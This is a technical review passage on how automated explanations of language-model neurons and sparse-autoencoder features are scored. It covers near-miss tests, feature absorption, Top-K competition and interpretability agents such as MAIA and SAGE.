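The low scores could also result from studying neurons individually. If a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, an explanation that names only one of them will have low recall, however precise its wording. Huang and colleagues concluded that groups of neurons would probably be better to study. But the low scores don't prove that the neurons responded to several concepts, because a poor explanation could also score low for a neuron with a single clear role.

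GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are also old now. Huang and colleagues warned against assuming that their results apply to other kinds of models. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current explanations, but the same kinds of error still occur.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of SAE features with inaccurate explanations. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that explanation did not activate it at all. The feature responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written from a more specific explanation activated it strongly. The other feature's explanation was "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples illustrate the advantages of a new explanation method, so they don't show how common such errors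 are.

### A simpler input test and a test of outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) simplified the input test to apply it to thousands of neurons and features. For each explanation, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers recorded the highest activation in each sentence, and an explanation passed if the average of these values was higher for the first five.

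An overly broad explanation can easily pass this test. They instructed Gemini to make the second five sentences "completely unrelated" to the explanation, so none of them are near misses. Suppose the explanation is "American football positions", and one of the first five sentences mentions a tight end. If that sentence has an activation of 8 and the other nine have none, the averages are 1.6 and 0, and the explanation passes. If each of the first five sentences has a one in ten chance of mentioning a tight end, at least one will do so 41% of the time.

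Explanations based on the strongest activations passed for 86% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with between 40% and 56% of SAE features from GPT-2 small and from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The higher rate doesn't show that the neurons had better explanations. A neuron usually has a nonzero activation on every text, so even an irrelevant explanation would pass about half the time by chance. An SAE feature may have an activation of zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure.

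Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether explanations described a feature's effect on the model's output. They had the model write text while they held the feature's activation at a high value, then did the same with two random features. A language model read the explanation and tried to pick the set of texts produced with the explained feature, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. For the Llama neurons, the explanations that did best on the input test passed it 90% of the time but the output test only 39% of the time.

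In one example, a feature activated mainly on texts about business and competition but made the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. Explanations based on both generally did best on the two tests.

Constructed inputs also helped with features that seemed never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts using the tokens that these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of such features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successes came from prompts with a single word after the token that marks the start of a text. So a feature that doesn't activate on a corpus may still activate on text the corpus doesn't contain.

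### Separate scores for separate errors

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replaced the single score with four, to show why an explanation fails.

- **Clarity** compares activations on texts that a language model wrote from the explanation with activations on random natural texts.
- **Responsiveness** tests whether natural texts that fit the explanation have higher activations than natural texts that don't.
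- **Purity** uses the same natural texts, and falls if texts that don't fit the explanation are among the strongest activations.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity is closest to the precision that Huang and colleagues measured. It is the absolute value of $2A-1$, where $A$ is the probability that a generated text has a higher activation than a random one. Suppose a share $p$ of the generated texts activate an SAE feature, and none of the random texts do. If ties count as one half, then

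$$A=p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 2A-1=p$$

Here, clarity is the share of generated texts that activate the feature. Purity has more to do with false alarms. It is the feature's precision as a classifier, averaged over every possible threshold, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one.

One feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" had the explanation "belt". Generated texts about belts didn't activate the feature well, so the explanation scored low on clarity. It scored high on responsiveness and purity, because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word "belt" and few of the other natural texts do. Measuring only responsiveness and purity would have missed the error. Testing the feature on a near miss, such as a sentence about buckling a leather belt, would reveal it.

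Puri and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 random neurons or features at a time. This table gives averages for explanations from the same method, applied to one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| What the explanations describe | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features of an SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Features of an SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

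SAE features had higher purity than neurons, which fits the idea that they respond to fewer unrelated concepts. But their clarity was lower, especially in the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so an explanation is more likely to miss the exact concept a feature responds to.

They also confirmed that high simulation scores can be misleading. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and lower purity.

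### Checking the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which scores can detect an explanation that is too broad or too narrow. They start with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
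| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Only F1 gives the correct explanation the highest score by itself.

They turned this idea into two tests. Both start with a correct explanation and a list of the inputs it covers. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of those inputs from the list, which makes the explanation too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. This table shows how often six of the 18 scores they studied fell by more than 0.001, averaged over tests on vision and language models.

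| Score | Missing Labels | Extra Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation on the strongest activations and random inputs | 88% | 60% |

The last row resembles the simulation scores of the GPT-2 XL project. Taking half the inputs from the strongest activations makes the correlation behave more like recall, which can't detect an overly broad explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why the neurons Huang and colleagues studied had high simulation scores but fairly low F1 scores.

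Balanced accuracy fails because most features are rarely active. Suppose a share $\gamma$ of all inputs activate a neuron, and the explanation covers these plus an equal number of others. It is then wrong about a share $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the silent inputs, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to

$$1-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

If one input in 1,000 activates the neuron, the score falls by only 0.0005. But precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, however rare the activations are.

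The extra inputs in this check are random, whereas a real explanation that is too broad usually adds related inputs, for example by saying "animal" instead of "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they used real broader categories. They also stress that passing both checks shows only that a score avoids two basic failures, not that it is reliable.

Tests that use only generated texts have the opposite bias and tend to favor explanations that are too narrow. Texts written from the explanation "dog" will all activate the pet neuron, but the test won't show that texts about cats activate it too. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring precision on generated texts and recall on natural texts, then combining the two with F1, as Huang and colleagues did.

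Researchers can also include extra activating texts and near misses in a test if they weight the results to correct for it. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million contexts activated the tight-end feature, and 900 others mentioned a different football position. In a test with 50 texts of each kind, each activating text represents two contexts, and each near miss represents 18. With these weights, the estimated precision of "American football positions" is the correct figure, 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. Without them, the estimate would be 50%.

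## When a feature stays silent on an input that seems to fit

Suppose the explanation of a feature is "tight ends in a text about football", but the feature doesn't activate on "Gronkowski, the tight end, caught two touchdowns". There are three likely reasons:

- The explanation is too broad. For instance, the feature may activate only where a text mentions the position without naming the player.
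- The feature has a gap. It activates on tight ends in general, but a feature for Gronkowski activates here instead.
- The text differs from the activating ones in a way that nobody noticed. The only sign of football before "end" is a player's name, because "touchdowns" comes too late to affect the activation.

If every text that fits an explanation fails to activate the feature, as with the Dart feature in *SAEExplainer*, the explanation is probably wrong. If only some of them fail, the result is harder to interpret. A researcher can always narrow the explanation by listing exceptions, such as "tight ends except Gronkowski", so no test can prove that the feature has a gap. But if the exceptions look arbitrary and another feature covers them, calling them a gap is more useful, because someone who wants to find every mention of a tight end then knows to use both features.

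### Measuring sensitivity without an explanation

One way to test a feature separately from its explanation is to leave the explanation out. Tian, Tian and Hu, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this in three steps:

1. They collected 15 texts that activate a feature, including the ten with the strongest activations. Each text had up to ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
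2. The language model GPT-4.1-mini read these texts, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten similar ones.
3. They ran the new texts through the model and counted how many activated the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

In early trials where GPT-4.1-mini also received an automatic explanation of the feature, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some explanations were too general.

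Their most detailed results are for an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met their criteria for testing. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of the 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

About 6% of the features that looked interpretable failed to activate on at least half of the new texts, but most features did well. The abstract's statement that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity" can suggest otherwise. Still, a good interpretability score doesn't rule out large gaps, and the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity scores was only 0.24.

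The low scores could have come from badly written test texts. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. At least one of the annotators was an author of the paper. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of 24 texts that did activate the feature "indistinguishable".

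This is good evidence that most of the failed texts matched the visible pattern. However, the samples were small, so the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. The ratings also can't show that the texts were equivalent for the model, which may respond to a difference that people overlook.

One such difference was the position of the word that should have activated the feature. In about 30% of the generated texts, this word had five or fewer tokens before it. These texts failed to activate the feature more often than others did, though most still activated it. Eight features had a high interpretability score but a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them this may have been because the texts started with the word. Additional words can matter too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that an SAE loses when adjectives are added to a noun.

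### How much the sensitivity figures can show

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of one feature's sensitivity. If a feature activates on 80% of similar texts, it has a 3.3% chance of activating on five or fewer out of ten. Among 1,347 such features, about 44 would have a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or less by chance, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. The chance of activating on two or fewer is below 1 in 10,000, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the 23 lowest scores. This calculation assumes that the ten texts are independent, but GPT-4.1-mini wrote them all in one response, so they could share a flaw.

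To be tested, a feature had to activate on at least 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, which ruled out the rarest, and on at least 90% of its own examples after Tian, Tian and Hu shortened them. The second requirement excluded an average of 51% of the remaining features in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in SAEs with a million. The results therefore mostly describe fairly common features that don't need much context.

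Wider SAEs, meaning those with more features, had lower sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The shortening test excluded more features from the wider SAEs, so the groups being compared aren't equivalent. But the trend persisted after changing the 90% requirement or adjusting for how often features activate, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven types.

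### Feature absorption

One known cause of gaps is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered this while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. First letters are convenient to study because a program can check them exactly. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes to read the letter from the model's internal activations on the word.

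In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to respond to words that start with "s". It activated on most of them but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

The penalty on feature activations during training explains why this happens. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the SAE has to reconstruct $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. It can do this in two ways:

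| | Active features | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $\mathbf{g}$ at strength 1 and $\mathbf{s}$ at strength 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$ | About 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption has a lower total activation, so training favors it. The general feature must then stay off on "short". Its encoder can achieve this by using $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s}$ as its weights:

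$$(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s})\cdot\mathbf{g}=1 \qquad\qquad (\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})=0$$

The weighted sum is 1 for other words that start with "s" and 0 for "short", so the feature activates only on the other words.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped activating whenever the specific concept was present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) extends this approach to much larger sets of artificial concepts. Since the true concepts are known, researchers can measure a feature's gaps without relying on a written explanation.

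Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Their method probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

### Checking for an absorbing feature

Finding an absorbing feature starts with listing the features that activate on the near miss. The best candidates are those that don't activate on the texts where the general feature activates as expected. For "short", this comparison would turn up feature 1085.

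The next question is whether the candidate supplies the missing information. If $\mathbf{p}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the general concept, such as the one a probe has learned, then feature $j$ contributes

$$c_j=f_j(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

in that direction. Here $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction. The direction of feature 1085 was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as that of feature 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

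Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The effect therefore came from that component rather than from the feature's other information about "short".

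In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler measure that doesn't need a probe. For 18 Top-K SAEs, they counted how often a word failed to activate the general feature for its first letter but activated a more specific one. Across the SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with a probe-based measure. The count still requires a label for each input, and a high correlation across SAEs doesn't guarantee the right answer for a single near miss.

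The absorbing feature may also activate on tokens that don't fit the main feature. In one SAE, Zhang and colleagues found that the main feature for "s" missed 682 of the test tokens that start with the letter. Other features absorbed 486 of these, and a feature for "st" accounted for 306 of them. But the "st" feature also activated on "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens it activated on started with "s". A search limited to features that activate only on tokens starting with "s" would have missed it.

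Across the 36 SAEs in their study, absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed. Other misses occurred because the SAE had no good feature for the letter, or because the model itself represented the letter weakly. For example, the feature for "b" often missed Indonesian verbs that start with "ber". A probe still classified 84 of these missed verbs correctly, and absorption explained only one of the 84.

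Finding a related feature on the near miss is therefore not enough. Two features can also activate together without one being a special case of the other. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a supposedly more specific feature activated only where the general one was weakly active, on texts unrelated to the general concept.

Several features may also divide a concept between them while having explanations that are too similar. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features in one SAE that all broadly refer to coffee. For each feature, the researchers chose ten words that should have activated it according to its description, but the descriptions distinguished the features poorly. If a text about coffee activates only one of the five, that may not be a gap in the other four. If one feature consistently covers coffee shops and another covers coffee beans, the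 researcher should narrow both explanations.

### Competition for a fixed number of active features

In a Top-K SAE, a feature can also stay silent because other features score higher, since the SAE keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores. A feature among the top $k$ will still be off if its score is negative, because the SAE applies ReLU after selecting them.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that these kept the original meaning. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with every combination of three values of $k$ and three widths. This table gives the average sensitivity of features they classified as rare.

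| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features kept ($k$) | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Total number of features | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Keeping more features (a larger $k$) lowered sensitivity, while the total number of features made little difference. The additional features have low scores, and many of these scores are close together, so a small change in wording can change which features make the cutoff. The gap in score between the last feature kept and the first one rejected was less than 0.01 for 10% of the examples when $k$ was 32, and for 54% when $k$ was 128.

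A feature's distance from the cutoff predicted well whether it would stay selected after a paraphrase. Among the one-eighth of selected features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the one-eighth farthest from it. Part of the effect of $k$ may arise because a higher $k$ counts weaker activations as active and includes them in the average. For example, a feature ranked 100th counts as active when $k$ is 128 but not when $k$ is 32.

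These results seem to conflict with those of Tian, Tian and Hu, who found higher average sensitivity in SAEs with more active features and lower sensitivity in wider ones, but the two studies tested different things. Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained their SAE on individual tokens, then applied it to the average of the model's internal activations over all the tokens in a text. Their "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of the tokens in a sample. About three-quarters of the working features in their largest SAE were even rarer, and they left these out of their averages. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about how a typical feature behaves on individual tokens.

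There also appears to be a trade-off between sparsity and absorption, because keeping more features active on each input reduces absorption. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features, Zhang and colleagues found absorption rates of 22% to 32% when $k$ was between 20 and 40. The rate was no higher than 2.4% in any Top-K SAE with $k$ of at least 160.

### A repair for features near the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also changed the training to keep features active across paraphrases. They added a penalty for each text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$:

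$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i\in S(x)}\Big[\gamma-\big(a_i(x')-B(x')\big)\Big]_+$$

$S(x)$ is the set of features active on the original text, and $a_i(x')$ is the score of feature $i$ on the paraphrase. $B(x')$ is a kind of average of the scores of the eight features just below the cutoff, weighted toward the higher scores. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so a feature adds to the penalty unless its score exceeds that average by at least $\gamma = 0.01$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accurate reconstruction.

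On texts not used to develop it, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error (0.880 and 0.888). A simpler method that only widened the gap at the cutoff roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. The repair had less effect on other models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell slightly for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.647 to 0.639.

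Much of the improvement may come from features activating more easily on any text. In another of their measurements, the repair increased the share of rare features that stayed active on a paraphrase from 69% to about 76%, but it also increased how often they activated on a paraphrase of a different text, from 45% to 51%. The difference between the two rates hardly changed, going from 24 to 25 percentage points. Activating more easily on any text would raise a feature's score on a test that counts only successful activations, so a repaired SAE also needs testing on near misses that should not activate the feature.

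### A diagnostic sequence

Before changing an explanation because of a near miss, a researcher can take four steps. The second and third apply only to SAE features.

1. Check the threshold. Look at the score before ReLU or any other cutoff, on every token. If the score is just below the threshold, or if similar texts activate the feature only weakly, the near miss is a borderline case. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a JumpReLU SAE, where each feature has its own threshold. After a paraphrase, 62% of the activations closest to the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it.
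2. Look for an absorbing feature. List the other features that activate on the near miss, and check whether one of them supplies the missing concept. If setting it to zero makes the model lose that information, the feature under test probably has a gap and its explanation may be fine.
3. Look for competition. In a Top-K SAE, compare the feature's rank with $k$. If $k$ is 64 and the feature ranks 70th with a positive score, a slightly different wording might bring it back. Absorbed features usually rank much lower. When $k$ was 80 or more, Zhang and colleagues found that their median rank was between 500 and 2,900.
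4. Narrow the explanation. If the first three steps find nothing, change the near miss one element at a time until the feature activates. For the Gronkowski sentence, the researcher could put "After the huddle" at the beginning, or replace the name with "Smith". If the feature activates only after the first change, the original sentence probably had too little football context before the phrase, and the explanation should mention that requirement. If it activates after the name changes, the researcher should try other famous tight ends before adding an exception for named players. Either way, the new explanation needs testing on new texts, because the researcher wrote it to fit the old ones.

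## Having a language model search for counterexamples

A language model can repeatedly test and revise an explanation by itself. It suggests texts that might contradict the explanation, receives the neuron's or feature's activations on them, and revises the explanation. The simplest methods need one or two extra prompts, while the most elaborate use agents, which are language models that choose and run a series of experiments with software tools.

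### Revising explanations of GPT-2 neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. After writing an explanation, GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples. The researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the explanation. OpenAI reported that this raised the explanations' scores.

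Higher scores don't necessarily mean that the revised explanations had more accurate boundaries. The simulation scores rarely penalize an explanation for being too broad, so correctly narrowing one could leave its score almost unchanged. The project's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

### Showing near misses before the first explanation

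A simpler method is to show the explainer some near misses from the start. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 activating texts per feature and no non-activating ones. EleutherAI later added to Delphi a "contrastive explainer" that puts both kinds of text in the same prompt. The example settings allow up to 15 activating texts and five non-activating ones, found by the search for texts with similar embeddings. The aim is to stop the explainer from naming things that the non-activating texts also contain.

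For the tight-end feature, five texts about quarterbacks would give the explainer a good reason not to answer "American football". But the software chooses the five texts before any explanation exists. If none of them mentions the tight end of a rope, the prompt contains no evidence against "the words *tight end* in any context", and the explainer has no way to get another text. The tree-based method of Ma and colleagues partly avoids this by refining explanations over several rounds. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) also uses contrasting examples, but to label neurons in image models.

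### MAIA, an agent that edits images

An agent can choose each test after seeing the result of the last one. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an early example called MAIA, which studies neurons in image models. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and works in a loop:

1. GPT-4V writes a short program that runs an experiment on the neuron.
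2. The software runs the program and returns the images and their activations, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted.
3. GPT-4V updates its hypotheses and either writes another program or gives its final description.

The programs can retrieve the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly, generate new images and edit existing ones. They can also use a second copy of GPT-4V to describe the results. The second copy has no access to the earlier experiments, which is meant to limit confirmation bias.

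MIT describes a case in which MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible triggers for a neuron. Adding a bow tie to an image of a face increased the activation. The two images are a minimal pair if the editing tool changed nothing else. Adding a hat or glasses would be a useful control, to check whether the neuron responds to any added object, not only ties.

The editing tool sometimes failed to follow instructions. Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, because asking the tool to remove something was less reliable. An agent that doesn't notice a failed edit could conclude that the bow tie is irrelevant when it is still in the picture.

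"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models. It compared MAIA's descriptions with those of MILAN, which labels a fixed set of strongly activating images without running experiments. Human experts also used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each description with the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst. Images matching MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than those matching MILAN's in all three models, and often about as strongly as those matching the experts'.

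This is good evidence that MAIA found relevant concepts, but weak evidence about boundaries, because the neutral images showed unrelated things, such as a red bus or a field of flowers.

A second test used 85 artificial neurons whose triggers were known. Some responded to a single concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present. A dog without a leash, for example, is a near miss for a neuron that responds to dogs only when a leash is present. Human judges saw the true trigger and chose the better of two descriptions. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time.

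Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human supervision, partly because it drew conclusions from small samples. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for a newer agent, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that can run up to 25 rounds of experiments to label a visual concept.

### SAGE, an agent for SAE features

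Text is easier to edit reliably than images. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that explains SAE features of language models. GPT-5 plays every role in it:

1. It reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. The instructions require at least one to concern what should not activate the feature.
2. For each explanation, it writes a test text and receives the feature's activation.
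3. It accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or writes a different test for the same explanation.
4. After the tests, it reviews the evidence, can request a few more tests, and combines the accepted explanations into a final one.

Neuronpedia explained one feature of Qwen3-4b as "English negative contractions using *n't*". SAGE corrected this explanation by testing two near misses, "won't" and "don't". Neither activated the feature, so SAGE concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't".

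In another case, Neuronpedia described a feature of Gemma 2 2B as responding to ways of coordinating parallel programs, especially locks. SAGE found that the feature activated on such code in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door". This rules out the explanation that the feature simply responds to the word *lock*, but it supports Neuronpedia's explanation, which didn't cover door locks.

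Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten random features from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 to write the explanations for both. They scored the explanations for generative and predictive accuracy. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature to at least half the highest activation in the ten original texts. Predictive accuracy is a form of simulation scoring that uses other texts with strong, medium and weak activations. This table averages their results over the four layers.

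| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gains in generative accuracy suggest that SAGE's explanations are more precise. But generative accuracy can't show that an explanation is too narrow, because it is measured only on texts written from that explanation. Predictive accuracy should catch some of these errors, and it improved much less. Neither score uses a set of near misses.

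SAGE's main loop also tends to produce tests that confirm an explanation, because each test text is meant to activate the feature. For the explanation "American football positions", GPT-5 could write a sentence about a tight end, get a strong activation and accept the explanation. The negative hypotheses and the final review reduce this risk, but only if GPT-5 proposes a position that doesn't activate the feature.

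### Testing each hypothesis with matched negatives

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, made negative tests a fixed part of the loop. Their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It orders the hypotheses by their average rank across seven measures, then revises them to improve the weakest results. In one case, it replaced an explanation about "knowledge and understanding" in technology with one about informal French.

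They report that with Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the revised explanations ranked first for about 80% of features. This doesn't by itself show a large improvement, because there were up to four revised explanations for each original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for 37% of features, more often than expected by chance.

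The win rates therefore don't show that revision helped on average, though the French example shows that it can fix a serious error. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the agent writes test texts for each hypothesis, so an explanation could rank higher just by having easier texts.

### A comparison with human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) tested whether an agent could fix the errors in Delphi's explanations. They began by checking its explanations of 50 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B by hand. A good explanation had to account for most of the activations, be short, survive attempts to break it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Of the 50 explanations, 19 failed:

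- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input although the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers described in 14.
- Two were wrong. One said "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

Near misses would be most useful for the first and last groups, which make up nine of the 19 failures. For the output features, an agent also needs to change the activation and see what the model writes.

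The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and could test a hypothesis in four ways:

- **Positive tests** are texts that should activate the feature.
- **Negative tests** are texts that should not. For a feature that seemed to respond to "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.
- **Contrastive pairs** differ only in the element that the hypothesis says is important.
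- **Break tests** are unusual texts designed to prove the hypothesis wrong.

The agent could also look up weaker activations and non-activating texts, raise or lower the feature's activation while the model generated text, and score its own explanations. In some cases it clearly improved on Delphi. Delphi had explained one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

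Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The human experts could test their own prompts on Neuronpedia and change the feature's activation. This table gives the average scores.

| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
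| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score measures how well the similarity between an explanation and a text predicts whether the text activates the feature. Of the three scores, only this one doesn't use a language model as a judge.

The agent did about as well as Delphi despite all its experiments. The experts did much worse than both, even though they had written their explanations to meet the criteria that 19 of Delphi's 50 explanations had failed.

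### Why the careful explanations scored lower

In one clear example of the problem, Delphi explained a feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation said that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59%.

Such a result could mean that the human explanation is wrong, that the judge failed to apply it, or that the test doesn't reward exact boundaries.

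The choice of non-activating texts matters for the third reason. Parkhamchuk and Payne don't specify which ones they used for scoring. Delphi uses near misses only if the user selects that option, so the texts were probably random. In that case, correctly excluding near misses would add almost nothing to an explanation's score. Paulo and colleagues themselves say the choice of non-activating texts needs improvement.

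But random texts can't explain why the human explanation lost 38.5 points. Suppose half the texts in the test activated the feature. The judge's error rates on activating and non-activating texts then add up to 5% for the short explanation and 82% for the longer one. The longer explanation covers every text that contains "so far", so a judge who applied both literally would miss no more activating texts with the longer one. The extra errors would have to come from non-activating texts, at least 77% of which would have to contain "thus far" or "to date". That is practically impossible with random texts, and unlikely even with near misses.

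The judge therefore probably misapplied the longer explanation. It may have required a text to contain both "so far" and "to date", or looked for a more complicated pattern. Either would be a failure of the judge or of the explanation's wording, whether or not the feature activates on "thus far".

The human explanation may still be slightly wrong. Gemma 2 2B processes text from left to right, so the activation on "so" must be the same in "They have won every game so far" and "They have won every game so easily". If the feature activates there, it may respond to contexts where "far" is a likely next word. The second sentence would then be a false alarm for both explanations. This error is small compared with the difference in scores.

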